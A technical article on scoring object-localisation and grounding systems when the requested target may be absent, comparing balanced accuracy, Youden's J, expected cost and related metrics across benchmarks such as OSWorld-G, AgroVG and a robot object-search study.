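Three of the five commercial models recognised about nine in ten healthy plants and at least two thirds of the wrong names. The two GPT models marked a disease on more than half of the healthy plants, but the F1 scores do not show these errors. Both GPT models located true targets better than Gemini 4 Argon, which returned nothing for more than twice as many healthy plants as they did. Gemini 4 Argon also returned nothing for 10.2% of true targets, compared with about 1% for the GPT models.

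The labels limit how high these figures can go. A plant pathologist checked 300 of the images without knowing which names the benchmark treated as correct. The pathologist agreed that the named disease was not visible on 81.8% of the 99 wrong-name images and 90.5% of the 42 healthy plants. A model that agreed with the pathologist on every image would therefore reject only about 82% of the wrong names, not far above Gemini 4 Argon's 77.4%. Some of the strongest models' remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels.

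The gap between the GPT models and the others is much too large for that explanation. The gap could depend partly on the prompt, though, since one sentence in the prompt changed the specificity of Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 44 points, and Alshehhi and colleagues queried each commercial model only once. Near matches were still harder for all six models in the table. The models returned nothing for 7.1% to 64.9% of the wrong names from the same crop, and for 40.7% to 92.0% of the names for the other images, most of which came from other crops.

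### Missing buttons

On the 54 infeasible requests in OSWorld-G, most models click something. *MEGA-GUI* cites earlier results in which models such as JEDI and UI-TARS, which specialise in locating screen elements, correctly refused between 0.0% and 18.5% of these requests, or at most 10 of the 54. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, especially with the separate feasibility check described earlier, which makes it write out its reasoning before deciding.

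A stricter version of that check wrongly rejected 5.3% of feasible requests, against 3.3% for the version *MEGA-GUI* adopted. (*MEGA-GUI* calls this figure the false positive rate, the reverse of the usage here.) On OSWorld-G, the stricter version caught about 5 more infeasible requests but wrongly rejected about 10 more feasible ones.

Which version gives more correct responses depends on the share of requests that are infeasible. The stricter check gains 9.5 points on infeasible requests (78.0% against 68.5%) and loses at most 2.0 points on feasible ones, so it comes out ahead whenever more than about 17% of requests are infeasible. In OSWorld-G, just under 10% are. This calculation assumes the measured rates are exact, but with 54 infeasible requests, the margin of error on a rate of 68.5% is about 12 points either way, so the true difference between the two versions could be much smaller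 or larger.

Some studies leave out infeasible requests. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined where ten models click when they miss, using OSWorld-G and four other datasets, and dropped the OSWorld-G refusal examples before scoring. This is reasonable for that question, because a click's distance from a target can't be measured if the target doesn't exist. But it makes the scores hard to compare with scores that include those requests. A model that hits 70% of the 510 feasible targets and never refuses would score 63.3% if the infeasible requests were included.

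They found that between 74% and 88% of missed clicks landed on another interface element, far more than random clicking would produce. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models missed, two or more of them clicked the same wrong element. In one of their examples, the instruction is to review an invoice, and the tempting wrong element is a button that pays it.

All of these misses happened on screens that contained the target. If models are just as likely to click a plausible alternative when the target is missing, a forced click will often land on a working button, which can do more harm than a click on the background. Measuring how often this happens would require the examples that Zhang and colleagues removed.

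### Objects that leave the view

Video also contains natural absences, when the camera turns away or the object moves out of sight. Park and colleagues tested VIRO on RefEgo, a set of first-person video clips in which some frames do not contain the described object. They reported accuracy over all frames and over only the frames that contain the object.

VIRO found the object in 36.2% of the frames that contained it, compared with 53.0% for MDETR+BH, a model from the RefEgo paper that was trained on the RefEgo dataset. Yet VIRO scored slightly higher over all frames, with 51.9% against 51.1%. Because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores on frames with and without the object, VIRO must have been right on more than 51.9% of the frames without it, and MDETR+BH on fewer than 51.1%.

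ViperGPT scored 27.6% on frames with the object and 23.0% overall, so by the same reasoning it must have made no prediction on fewer than 23% of the empty frames. The two systems therefore have nearly the same overall accuracy despite their different strengths, and a user who mainly wants to find the object would prefer the one with the lower overall accuracy.

### Training on target-absent inputs

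The AgroGround experiments also provide a controlled test, which the history of visual tracking lacks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-2B returned nothing on 67.3% of the 199 target-absent queries in AgroVG. After Alshehhi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on inputs that contained their targets, the rate fell to 1.0%. The rate was between 15.6% and 52.3% when the training mixture included healthy plants, and between 63.3% and 92.5% when it included wrong names. The base model and training recipe stayed the same, so the training examples caused the difference.

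This is good evidence that training only on inputs that contain the target can remove a model's ability to abstain. It is only indirect evidence about the effect of benchmark scores, which influence a model through developers' choices.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the same study. Alshehhi and colleagues took a model that rejected 30.2% of wrong names and trained it further with a reward for accurate boxes. The reward also gave credit for answering whenever the image contained a target, and the training never included a wrong name. The three resulting models rejected only 8.1% to 19.6% of wrong names, while models given ordinary supervised training on the same prompts rejected 31.9% to 36.5%. The two groups differed in both training method and reward, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

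Training on target-absent examples can reduce accuracy when the target is present. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on descriptions from RefCOCOg, after altering some of the descriptions to match nothing. With two altered descriptions for every correct one, specificity on new RefCOCOg examples rose from 30.5% to 97.3%, but accuracy on target-present examples fell from 88.2% to 83.1%.

The benefit carried over only partly to harder images. On GroundingME, the same model rejected 27.9% of target-absent descriptions, up from zero, but located only about 25% of the targets that were present, down from 38.8%. Much of what the model learned was evidently specific to the kind of altered description it saw in training.

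Alshehhi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added wrong names to their training mixture. Rejection of wrong names rose from 30.2% to between 52% and 62%, and pair accuracy rose from 19.5% to between 30% and 32%. But the models also returned nothing for 10% to 16% of the true names, up from 4.5%. Applying a confidence threshold to the original model gave nearly the same pair accuracy, 29.4%, with better localisation and no retraining.

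The worst cases of excessive abstention appeared on unfamiliar data. Alshehhi and colleagues used wrong names in training four models, and on AgroVG two of these models returned no box for 47% to 52% of the targets that were present. A test with only target-absent inputs would not reveal this failure, because a system that never answers gets a perfect score on it.

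## Balanced accuracy over target-present and target-absent inputs

Balanced accuracy (BA) gives target-present and target-absent inputs equal weight, so neither a system that always answers nor one that never answers can score above one half:

BA = (located TPR + specificity) / 2 = (located TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

The system in the five-outcome table has a located TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.35, so its balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.675. On target-present inputs, each of its 18 wrong locations lowers the score as much as each of its 12 empty answers.

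A detection-only version gives credit for any location on a target-present input, right or wrong. The same system gave a location for 88 of the 100 target-present inputs, so its detection-only balanced accuracy is (0.88 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.765. The two versions always differ by half the share of target-present inputs with a wrong location, which here is 0.18 / 2 = 0.09.

### An index from medicine and weather forecasting

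Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of a much older measure. In 1950 the statistician W. J. Youden proposed an index for rating diagnostic tests:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884 as a measure of successful predictions, and meteorologists know it as the Peirce skill score. Since specificity is 1 − FPR, J is simply the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 for a useless test, which comes out positive equally often for sick and healthy people. Balanced accuracy moves J to a scale from 0 to 1:

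BA = (J + 1) / 2

The two measures therefore always rank systems in the same order. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting BA because people find its scale more familiar. The paper is about choosing a "judge", a model or person who labels other models' answers, for example as safe or unsafe. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers 10 percentage points more often than another. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15 will on average measure a difference of only 6.1 points, because its errors multiply every true difference by J = 0.76 − 0.15 = 0.61. The judge with the highest J preserves the most of the difference.

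Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking the models in 75.2% of these choices, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

This argument supports the detection-only version, because a judge has nothing to locate. It doesn't apply to located hits. A system that detects a dog but places it in the wrong corner of the photograph has still counted the dog correctly, so the error doesn't distort an estimate of how common dogs are. The reason to use the located version is the behaviour it rewards.

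### Why always answering scores at most one half

A system that returns a location for every input has an FPR of 1 and a specificity of 0. Its balanced accuracy is half its located TPR, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if every location on a target-present input is right. A system that never answers has a located TPR of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.5. A system that always answers and locates 90% of targets scores 0.45, which is lower than the score of a system that never answers.

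Detection-only balanced accuracy gives 0.5 both to a policy that always answers and to one that never does. The located version treats them differently because, as Valmadre and colleagues pointed out for tracking, a policy that never answers automatically gets perfect specificity, while one that always answers must also locate every target correctly to get a perfect located TPR.

The same holds for a system that answers only some inputs but chooses them without regard to whether the target is there. Suppose that it answers a fraction a of all inputs and that, when the target is present, its location is right with probability q. Its located TPR is aq and its specificity is 1 − a, so

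BA = (aq + 1 − a) / 2 = 0.5 − a(1 − q) / 2

Unless q is 1, every increase in a lowers the score. On target-present inputs alone, uninformed guesses could only help.

To score above 0.5, a system needs a located TPR higher than its FPR, so it has to answer more often when the target is present. A system can score below 0.5 and still have some ability to tell target-present from target-absent inputs. For example, a system that answers 88% of target-present inputs and 75% of target-absent ones, but locates the target in only 70% of target-present inputs, scores 0.475. On a yes-or-no test, a developer could fix a score below 0.5 by reversing every answer, but this doesn't work for localisation because an empty answer can't be reversed into the right location.

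A study of automated peer review shows how much the choice of version can matter. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, gave models a scientific paper and the name of one kind of weakness, such as insufficient theoretical justification. The model had to describe that weakness or return "None". In 1,000 cases real reviewers had raised the weakness, and in 360 cases the paper lacked it, according to a language model's screening. (A person checked 29 of the 360 and agreed with 27.)

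DeepReviewer-14B, a model built to write reviews, produced a criticism in 95.0% of the 1,000 target-present cases and returned "None" in 12.2% of the 360 target-absent cases. Its detection-only balanced accuracy is 53.6%, just above the 50% a model would get by always answering. But in this calculation, any criticism of a paper that has the weakness counts as a success, even if the criticism is mistaken. If only correct criticisms counted, DeepReviewer-14B would need to be right in more than 87.8% of the target-present cases to stay above 50%, which means about 92% of the criticisms it made in those cases. ACTREVIEW-RL, the best model in the comparison, could be wrong much more often and stay above 50%, because it returned "None" in 78.3% of the target-absent cases while answering 95.4% of the target-present ones.

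### When answering pays

A system that is uncertain whether the target is present should give a location in some cases and an empty answer in others. To find the threshold, consider a test set of N inputs, of which a fraction π contain the target. Each correct location raises the located TPR by 1/(πN), and each correct empty answer raises the specificity by 1/((1 − π)N). Balanced accuracy rises by half as much in each case.

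Now consider one input. As before, p is the chance that the target is present, given what the system can see, and q the chance of naming the right place if it is. Leaving out the common factor 1/(2N), answering earns pq/π on average and silence earns (1 − p)/(1 − π). The system should answer only if

pq / π > (1 − p) / (1 − π)

When half of the inputs contain the target, this simplifies to

p > 1 / (1 + q)

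A system that is certain to find the right place if there is one (q = 1) should answer when p, the probability that the target is present, is above 0.5. This threshold rises as q falls, to about 0.56 at q = 0.8 and about 0.67 at q = 0.5.

A made-up example shows the rule at work. A system examines 200 screens, half of which contain the requested button, and sorts them by how likely the button is to be there:

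| Chance that the button is present | Screens | Button present | Button absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 76 |

Suppose q is 0.8 on every screen. If the system clicks only on the 80 screens most likely to contain the target, its located TPR is 57.6% and its specificity is 92%, so its balanced accuracy is 74.8%. Clicking on the 40 doubtful screens as well adds 19.2 hits on average and 16 false clicks, which raises balanced accuracy to 76.4%. This is consistent with the rule, because the probability that a doubtful screen contains the target is 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.56.

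If the doubtful screens tend to show two similar buttons, q may be only 0.5 for those screens. Clicking on them then adds 12 hits and the same 16 false clicks, which lowers the score from 74.8% to 72.8%. A benchmark that used only the 100 target-present screens would reward clicking on every screen in both cases.

The threshold for p rises with prevalence. With π = 0.9, it is 0.90 for q = 1, about 0.92 for q = 0.8 and about 0.95 for q = 0.5. The evidence the system needs doesn't change with prevalence, because its starting probability also rises, to 0.9 in this test set, before it sees the input. Dividing one side of the inequality by the other shows that a system should answer when what it observes is more than 1/q times as likely with the target present as with the target absent. For q = 0.8, that is 1.25 times.

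Two recent papers treat the case q = 1, where there is nothing to locate. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) includes a short proof that no other rule achieves a higher balanced accuracy. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the best achievable score, which is 1 minus half the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of p/π and (1 − p)/(1 − π). With localisation, the best achievable score is half the average of the larger of pq/π and (1 − p)/(1 − π).

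The rule also changes the incentive on OSWorld-G. Under plain accuracy, a model that cannot tell feasible requests from infeasible ones does best by clicking whenever its chance of a hit is above about 11%. Under balanced accuracy, such a model never gains by clicking, because its p always equals π and the condition for answering becomes q > 1, which is impossible.

### The price of equal weights

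Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of input equally, so if one kind is rarer, each error on it counts for more. OSWorld-G has 510 feasible and 54 infeasible requests, so one click on an infeasible request lowers balanced accuracy about as much as nine failures on feasible requests.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that medical researchers often overlook how the relative weight J gives to the two kinds of error depends on the share of people tested who are ill. Youden had written that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but that is true only if half of the people tested are ill. If a quarter are ill, choosing the test threshold with the highest J treats one missed patient as being as bad as three false alarms. If three quarters are ill, it treats one false alarm as being as bad as three missed patients.

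Smits illustrates the consequence with two imaginary groups of 120 people, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other 75%. A test with three possible thresholds has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. A decision-maker who considers both kinds of error equally bad should use the strictest threshold in the first group and the middle one in the second, but J is highest at the middle threshold in both.

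Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems on a test set whose mix of inputs is arbitrary. If the developer of a system in use knows how often targets will be missing and how harmful each kind of error is, balanced accuracy is a poor basis for setting the threshold. Smits recommends calculating the threshold from those quantities instead.

### Why plain accuracy is not enough

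Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs that a system handles correctly, also takes target-absent inputs into account. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, write it as a weighted average of the rates on the two kinds of input. For localisation, their formula becomes

accuracy = π × located TPR + (1 − π) × specificity

This formula gives balanced accuracy when π = 0.5. When absent targets are rare, specificity has almost no influence on accuracy. If 4% of the labels are "absent", as in the OxUvA tracking benchmark, a tracker that never reports an absence and locates 90% of the targets has an accuracy of 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%. A tracker that locates 85% of the targets and recognises 80% of the absences has a lower accuracy, 84.8%. Their balanced accuracies are 45% and 82.5%, respectively.

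Benchmark designers usually choose the share of target-absent inputs. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy for this reason. Its ratio of true to false claims comes from the researchers' sampling, and a model that always answers "no" is right about every false claim even if it can't tell places apart.

A change in the mix can even make an improved system look worse. Guesné and colleagues give an invented example of a model that predicts whether chemical compounds have a certain biological effect. The full set has 2,000 compounds, of which 60% have the effect, and the model's sensitivity is 0.68 and its specificity 0.85. When it abstains on the half that are unlike its training data, the two rates rise to 0.71 and 0.89, but 90% of the remaining compounds have the effect. Accuracy calculated from these figures falls from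 74.8% to 72.8%, although the model is now better at recognising both kinds of compound. Its balanced accuracy rises from 76.5% to 80.0%.

Plain accuracy is still the right measure if the test set has the same mix of target-present and target-absent inputs as actual use and all errors are equally serious. It then estimates the share of requests the system will handle correctly, which balanced accuracy doesn't do.

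### A robot asked for things it has never seen

*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) studies a robot that records images as it moves around and later has to locate an object or report that it is absent. The study used recordings of eight apartments from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. About 70% of the queries named an object that was in the apartment, and the rest named one that was not.

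Eight of the nine systems they compared work in two stages. A system first retrieves the five recorded images that seem to fit the query best, comparing the query either with the images themselves ("CLIP") or with written descriptions of them ("Caption"). It then makes its selection in one of four ways:

- Top-1 returns the best match and cannot abstain.
- LLM lets a language model read the descriptions and choose one image or none.
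- SAM3 runs the SAM 3 model on each of the five images and returns nothing if it finds the object in none of them.
- LLM+SAM3 gives the language model both the descriptions and SAM 3's results.

The ninth system, SAM3-all, skips retrieval and searches every recorded image. The table lists the systems by recall, here meaning located TPR. Paul and colleagues published the recall and specificity. The balanced accuracies are calculated from those two columns and do not appear in the paper.

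| System | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP/Top-1 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Caption/LLM+SAM3 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| CLIP/LLM | 76.8 | 8.7 | 42.8 |
| Caption/LLM | 76.8 | 8.5 | 42.7 |
| CLIP/LLM+SAM3 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| SAM3-all | 72.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Caption/Top-1 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| Caption/SAM3 | 63.8 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| CLIP/SAM3 | 58.0 | 83.3 | 70.7 |

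CLIP/Top-1 has the highest recall, so it would rank first in a test that used only objects that were in the apartment. On balanced accuracy it ranks eighth, and Caption/SAM3, which is eighth on recall, ranks first.

The two systems that rely on a language model alone are allowed to abstain but rarely do. Paul and colleagues let the language model infer objects that a description doesn't mention. If someone asks for dish soap and the description mentions a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may reasonably infer that the soap is probably there. This helps with incomplete descriptions, but it also leads the model to report objects that are absent. SAM 3 processes the image itself, and a separate component estimates whether the object is present before the system tries to locate it.

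SAM 3 works less well with longer descriptions. The recall of Caption/SAM3 was 17 points lower for queries such as "backpack by the couch" than for short names such as "microwave". The systems that used a language model had similar recall on both kinds of query, which partly explains why Caption/LLM+SAM3 finds more of the objects present.

The published specificities can't exactly match the definition given earlier. Caption/SAM3 has a *precision* (the share of its answers that were right) of 93.6%. Combined with its recall, this gives about 44 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 queries. With 3 wrong answers, a specificity of 92.5% implies 37 correct rejections, but only about 30 of every 100 queries named an absent object. The calculation must therefore have included some queries for objects that were present.

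The other published figures set limits on the true values. The recall figures fit 69 present and 31 absent objects per 100 queries. Even if all 3 of Caption/SAM3's wrong answers were for absent objects, it would have rejected 28 of the 31, so its balanced accuracy is between about 77% and 82%. By the same reasoning, Caption/LLM+SAM3, which gave 9 wrong answers, is between about 75% and 89%. These ranges overlap, so either system could be better, and the harmonic mean that Paul and colleagues use to rank the systems reverses their order.

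The larger difference remains after this correction. The two systems that rely on a language model alone left at most 5 of every 100 queries unanswered, so neither can have a balanced accuracy above about 47%. Every system that uses SAM 3 has a balanced accuracy of at least about 67%.

Paul and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical robot in a university building, with 21 queries for present objects and 15 for absent ones. Caption/SAM3 located 85.7% of the present objects and gave a false answer to one absent-object query, for a balanced accuracy of about 89.5%. CLIP/Top-1 located 47.6% of the present objects but again could not abstain, so it got every absent-object query wrong and its balanced accuracy was 23.8%.

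### Why both rates belong beside the mean

Collot and colleagues argue against reporting sensitivity and specificity as a pair, because one judge may have the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity, which leaves the choice between them open. Balanced accuracy settles the choice by weighting the two rates equally, but the robot's owner may value them differently. Taken at face value, the published rates of the two best systems put Caption/LLM+SAM3 about 15 points ahead in sensitivity and Caption/SAM3 about 15 points ahead in specificity, so their means are almost equal, at 78.2% and 77.9%. By the formula for plain accuracy, Caption/SAM3 would give more correct responses if fewer than about 51% of the requested objects were present, and Caption/LLM+SAM3 would if more were. Readers can't work this out from the means alone.

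The mean can also make a serious weakness look mild. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 test items by editing photographs of ordinary objects to remove one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They asked nine models whether the part was visible, once with the edited photograph and once with the original. The models didn't have to point to the part, so this tests only detection. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

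| | Part removed, correct (%) | Part present, correct (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1 [65.8, 74.2] | 97.1 [95.1, 98.3] | 83.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9 [42.3, 51.5] | 99.8 [98.8, 100.0] | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0 [45.4, 54.6] | 94.2 [91.7, 96.0] | 72.1 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6 [35.2, 44.2] | 96.2 [94.1, 97.6] | 67.9 |
| Human annotators | 97.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

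MiMo v2.6 Pro has a balanced accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 50% for a model that always called the part visible, but it missed three in five of the removed parts. The models differ almost entirely in the column for removed parts, where the best and worst of the nine are 30.5 points apart. Averaging with the other column, where they all do well, cuts this gap to 15.7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol also has a higher average than Grok 4.7, although it recognised slightly fewer of the removed parts. An inspector looking for missing parts would therefore need the separate rates.

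The human figures partly reflect how Luo and colleagues built the test. They re-edited any photograph that at least two of the three annotators got wrong, so the majority answer is correct on every item. The comparison still shows that people can see these absences, but it overstates how reliably they would notice missing parts in photographs that nobody had checked.

### What a small number of absent inputs does to the uncertainty

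Because each rate makes up half of the score, the smaller group of inputs usually determines how precise balanced accuracy is. With n₁ target-present and n₀ target-absent inputs, its standard error is approximately

½ × √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀ )

where TPR is the located true positive rate and TNR the specificity. A 95% margin of error is about twice this amount. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, and it becomes unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

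A model that locates 70% of the feasible targets in OSWorld-G and refuses 68.5% of the infeasible requests would have a balanced accuracy of about 69%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. About 90% of the squared standard error comes from the 54 infeasible requests. Adding more feasible requests could not bring the margin below about 6.2 points, but adding 54 more infeasible ones would reduce it to about 4.8. If the 564 requests were split evenly between the two kinds, the margin would be about 3.8 points.

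For comparison, *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) estimates the uncertainty at about one point on a test set of 2,021 power-line photographs, 766 of which show a defect. The physical robot had only 15 queries for absent objects. It answered one of them, which gives a specificity of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 99%. That uncertainty alone could change its balanced accuracy by more than 10 points.

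Even results from a large set of inputs can be misleading if the inputs are related. The 452 items in *MissingBench-Verified* come from only 175 photographs, some of which were used for up to ten items, each with a different part removed. A model that has trouble with one photograph may fail on several items, so confidence intervals that treat the items as independent will be too narrow. Results also vary between runs. When Luo and colleagues asked the models the same questions a second time, the share of removed parts that a model recognised changed by up to 3.9 percentage points.

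## What balanced accuracy hides, and other ways to combine the two rates

Balanced accuracy removes the reward for always answering, but it has other weaknesses. A different weighting or formula can fix some of them, while others affect any single-number metric.

### Silence can outscore a good locator

A system that finds 80% of targets and always answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.40, which is lower than the 0.50 of a system that never answers. This ranking looks absurd to someone who needs to find things, because only the first system is useful to them.

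The silent system is right more often than the locator when target-present and target-absent inputs are equally common. On 100 of each, the silent system is right 100 times and the locator 80 times. A locator with hit rate r is right more often than the silent system once the prevalence π exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is about 0.56 for r = 0.8. If 95% of inputs contain the target, the locator is right on 76% of all inputs and the silent system on 5%. A balanced accuracy below 0.5 therefore means that returning nothing would do better if both kinds of input counted equally, but the system may still be useful if enough inputs contain the target.

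Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, describes a way to make this reference point visible. She divides a system's average cost by the cost of the best strategy that ignores the input. In localisation that strategy is usually silence, since a fixed location rarely hits the target. With equal weights, the normalised cost is

(1 − located TPR) + FPR

The sum is 1 for silence, 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for the locator above, and 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 for the system in the five-outcome table. It equals 2(1 − BA), so it ranks systems in the same order as balanced accuracy, but a value above 1 immediately shows that a system does worse than silence.

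### Different errors behind the same score

A balanced accuracy of 0.75 can belong to a system that misses half of all targets and never raises a false alarm, or to one that finds every target and raises a false alarm on half of the other inputs. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, the study of power-line photographs, adds a third possibility, which is that the system declines to judge. Its models see a drone photograph of a piece of equipment and answer "normal", "defective" or "cannot judge". They don't have to point to the defect, so this is detection only. Because every photograph is in fact either normal or defective, the study counts "cannot judge" as an error on both kinds, which gives the identity

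BA = 1 − ½ (α + β + γ_D + γ_N)

Here β is the share of defective items that the model classifies as normal, and α is the share of normal items that it classifies as defective. The two γ terms are the shares of defective and normal items on which it abstains.

*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* then proves that, for a given balanced accuracy b, the four rates must add up to 2(1 − b), but b does not determine how that sum is divided among them. If b is at least 0.5, the sum is at most 1, so misses, false alarms, or refusals could each account for all of it, and no calculation from b alone can distinguish these cases.

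The study tested seven models, without special training, on 1,255 normal and 766 defective items. The refusal column in the table adds the two γ rates, so its maximum is 200%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Missed defects (%) | False alarms (%) | Refusals, both rates added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.0 | 0.0 | 70.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.7 | 1.0 | 60.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 | 8.9 | 31.8 | 43.7 |
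| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.5 | 64.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6 | 63.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.0 | 45.0 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 39.8 | 2.1 | 9.6 |

The two smallest models call most normal equipment defective, while the four best-scoring ones miss between 40% and 65% of the defects. InternVL3.5-2B called none of the 766 defects normal, so its miss rate is zero, but that rate doesn't show that it declined to judge 20.1% of them.

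According to the study, the most common pattern among the small models is to err mainly by refusing. But in its figures, refusals are the largest kind of error only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the two 2B models, false alarms outweigh refusals. Their scores are also below 0.5, outside the range the proposition covers.

The ranking can change depending on how the score treats refusals. In the localisation scoring used so far, an empty answer on a target-absent input counts as correct. If "cannot judge" on a normal item also counted as correct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would rise from 57.8% to about 69% and overtake InternVL3.5-8B, which would have about 67%. Whether that is fair depends on what happens after a refusal, because an inspector who has to look at the item again has not learned that it is sound.

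Localisation has its own version of the identity. If w is the share of target-present inputs with a wrong location and m the share with no location, then

BA = 1 − ½ (w + m + FPR)

For the five-outcome table this is 1 − ½ (0.18 + 0.12 + 0.35) = 0.675, as before. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also warns that balanced accuracy can be the same for different pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Another average would have the same problem, because any formula that turns several rates into one number gives some very different systems the same score. Publishing w, m and the FPR next to the score lets readers distinguish these systems.

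### Errors that cost different amounts

Clicking the wrong button can do more harm than clicking nothing, and a missed crack in an insulator can cost more than an unnecessary inspection. Balanced accuracy has no place for such differences. The general remedy is the *expected cost*, which multiplies the frequency of each error by its price:

expected cost = π (c_wrong × w + c_empty × m) + (1 − π) × c_false × FPR

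A metric can assign separate penalties to three errors: a wrong location, an empty answer when the target is present, and a location when it is absent. Suppose two systems both find 70% of targets, but one returns wrong locations for the other 30% and the other returns nothing. If their specificity is also equal, they have the same balanced accuracy. But if the penalty for a wrong location is three times the penalty for an empty answer, the first system's total penalty on target-present inputs is three times the second's.

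When wrong and empty answers on target-present inputs have the same price c, ranking by expected cost is the same as ranking by a weighted average:

λ × located TPR + (1 − λ) × specificity, where λ = πc / (πc + (1 − π) c_false)

Balanced accuracy sets λ = ½, which gives each error on the rarer kind of input more weight, as Ferrer also points out. Prevalence and the seriousness of each kind of error affect the combined score only through λ, so a user who can estimate both needs to set just one number.

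Which of the power-line models is better depends on the weight given to misses relative to false alarms. At the benchmark's prevalence, 1,000 photographs include 379 defective items and 621 normal ones. On these, InternVL3.5-2B raises about 432 more false alarms than InternVL3.5-8B but has about 240 fewer misses. If refusals carry no penalty, the 2B model has the lower total penalty whenever a miss counts as more than 432/240 = 1.8 false alarms, although its balanced accuracy is almost 25 points lower. If each refusal counts as much as a false alarm, because someone has to review the item, that threshold rises to 2.7.

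Real power lines have far fewer defects. At a prevalence of 1%, the models break even when a miss counts as much as about 109 false alarms if refusals carry no penalty, or 148 if they do. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* concludes that at realistic prevalence the smaller model would not be the better choice for any weight on misses that it would call routine. A break-even weight calculated on a benchmark applies only at that benchmark's prevalence.

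*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for every task in which a system makes a categorical decision. According to Ferrer, it is already standard in speaker and language recognition. But *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, notes that few people in biomedical imaging know it, whereas balanced accuracy is widely used.

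A harder problem is that a public benchmark serves many users, and no single set of error weights suits them all. Even for one user, the harm from an error may vary from input to input. In the invoice example from the click experiments, a wrong click pays a bill, while a wrong click on an empty part of the same screen does nothing. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) proposes a weighted accuracy that gives each example its own error weights, on the grounds that the harm differs between examples in most real uses. That measure is better when the weights are known. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable convention, as long as readers can see the two rates separately and apply their own weights.

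### Rare targets and false alarms

A high balanced accuracy doesn't mean that most of a system's answers are right. Suppose two systems are tested on 1,000 inputs, 50 of which contain the target (a prevalence of 5%). System A has a located TPR of 90% and a specificity of 90%, while system B has a located TPR of 82% and a specificity of 98%, so both have a balanced accuracy of 90%. Both also return a wrong location on 4% of target-present inputs.

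| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right locations | 45 | 41 |
| Wrong locations, target present | 2 | 2 |
| Locations returned, target absent | 95 | 19 |
| Share of returned locations that are right | 32% | 66% |

Two thirds of A's answers are wrong. B finds four fewer targets but produces 76 fewer false positives. If half of the inputs contained the target, 87% of A's answers and 93% of B's would be right, and the difference would hardly matter.

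The last row of the table is the precision, which depends on prevalence:

precision = π × located TPR / (π × (located TPR + w) + (1 − π) × FPR)

Because balanced accuracy leaves out prevalence, it does not measure precision in use. Readers can calculate precision for any prevalence from the three rates on the right-hand side, but not from the average alone. Small changes in the FPR matter most when false alarms outnumber targets. For half of A's answers to be right at 5% prevalence, its FPR would have to fall from 10% to about 4.5%, which would raise its balanced accuracy by less than 3 points.

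### The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the product

Several benchmarks combine the same two rates using formulas that score a system zero if either rate is zero. The table compares these formulas on four systems, each described by a pair (a, b), where a is the located TPR and b is the specificity.

| Score | Formula | (0.70, 0.65) | (0.95, 0.40) | Always answers (0.90, 0) | Never answers (0, 1) |
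|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (a + b) / 2 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | √(ab) | 0.675 | 0.616 | 0 | 0 |
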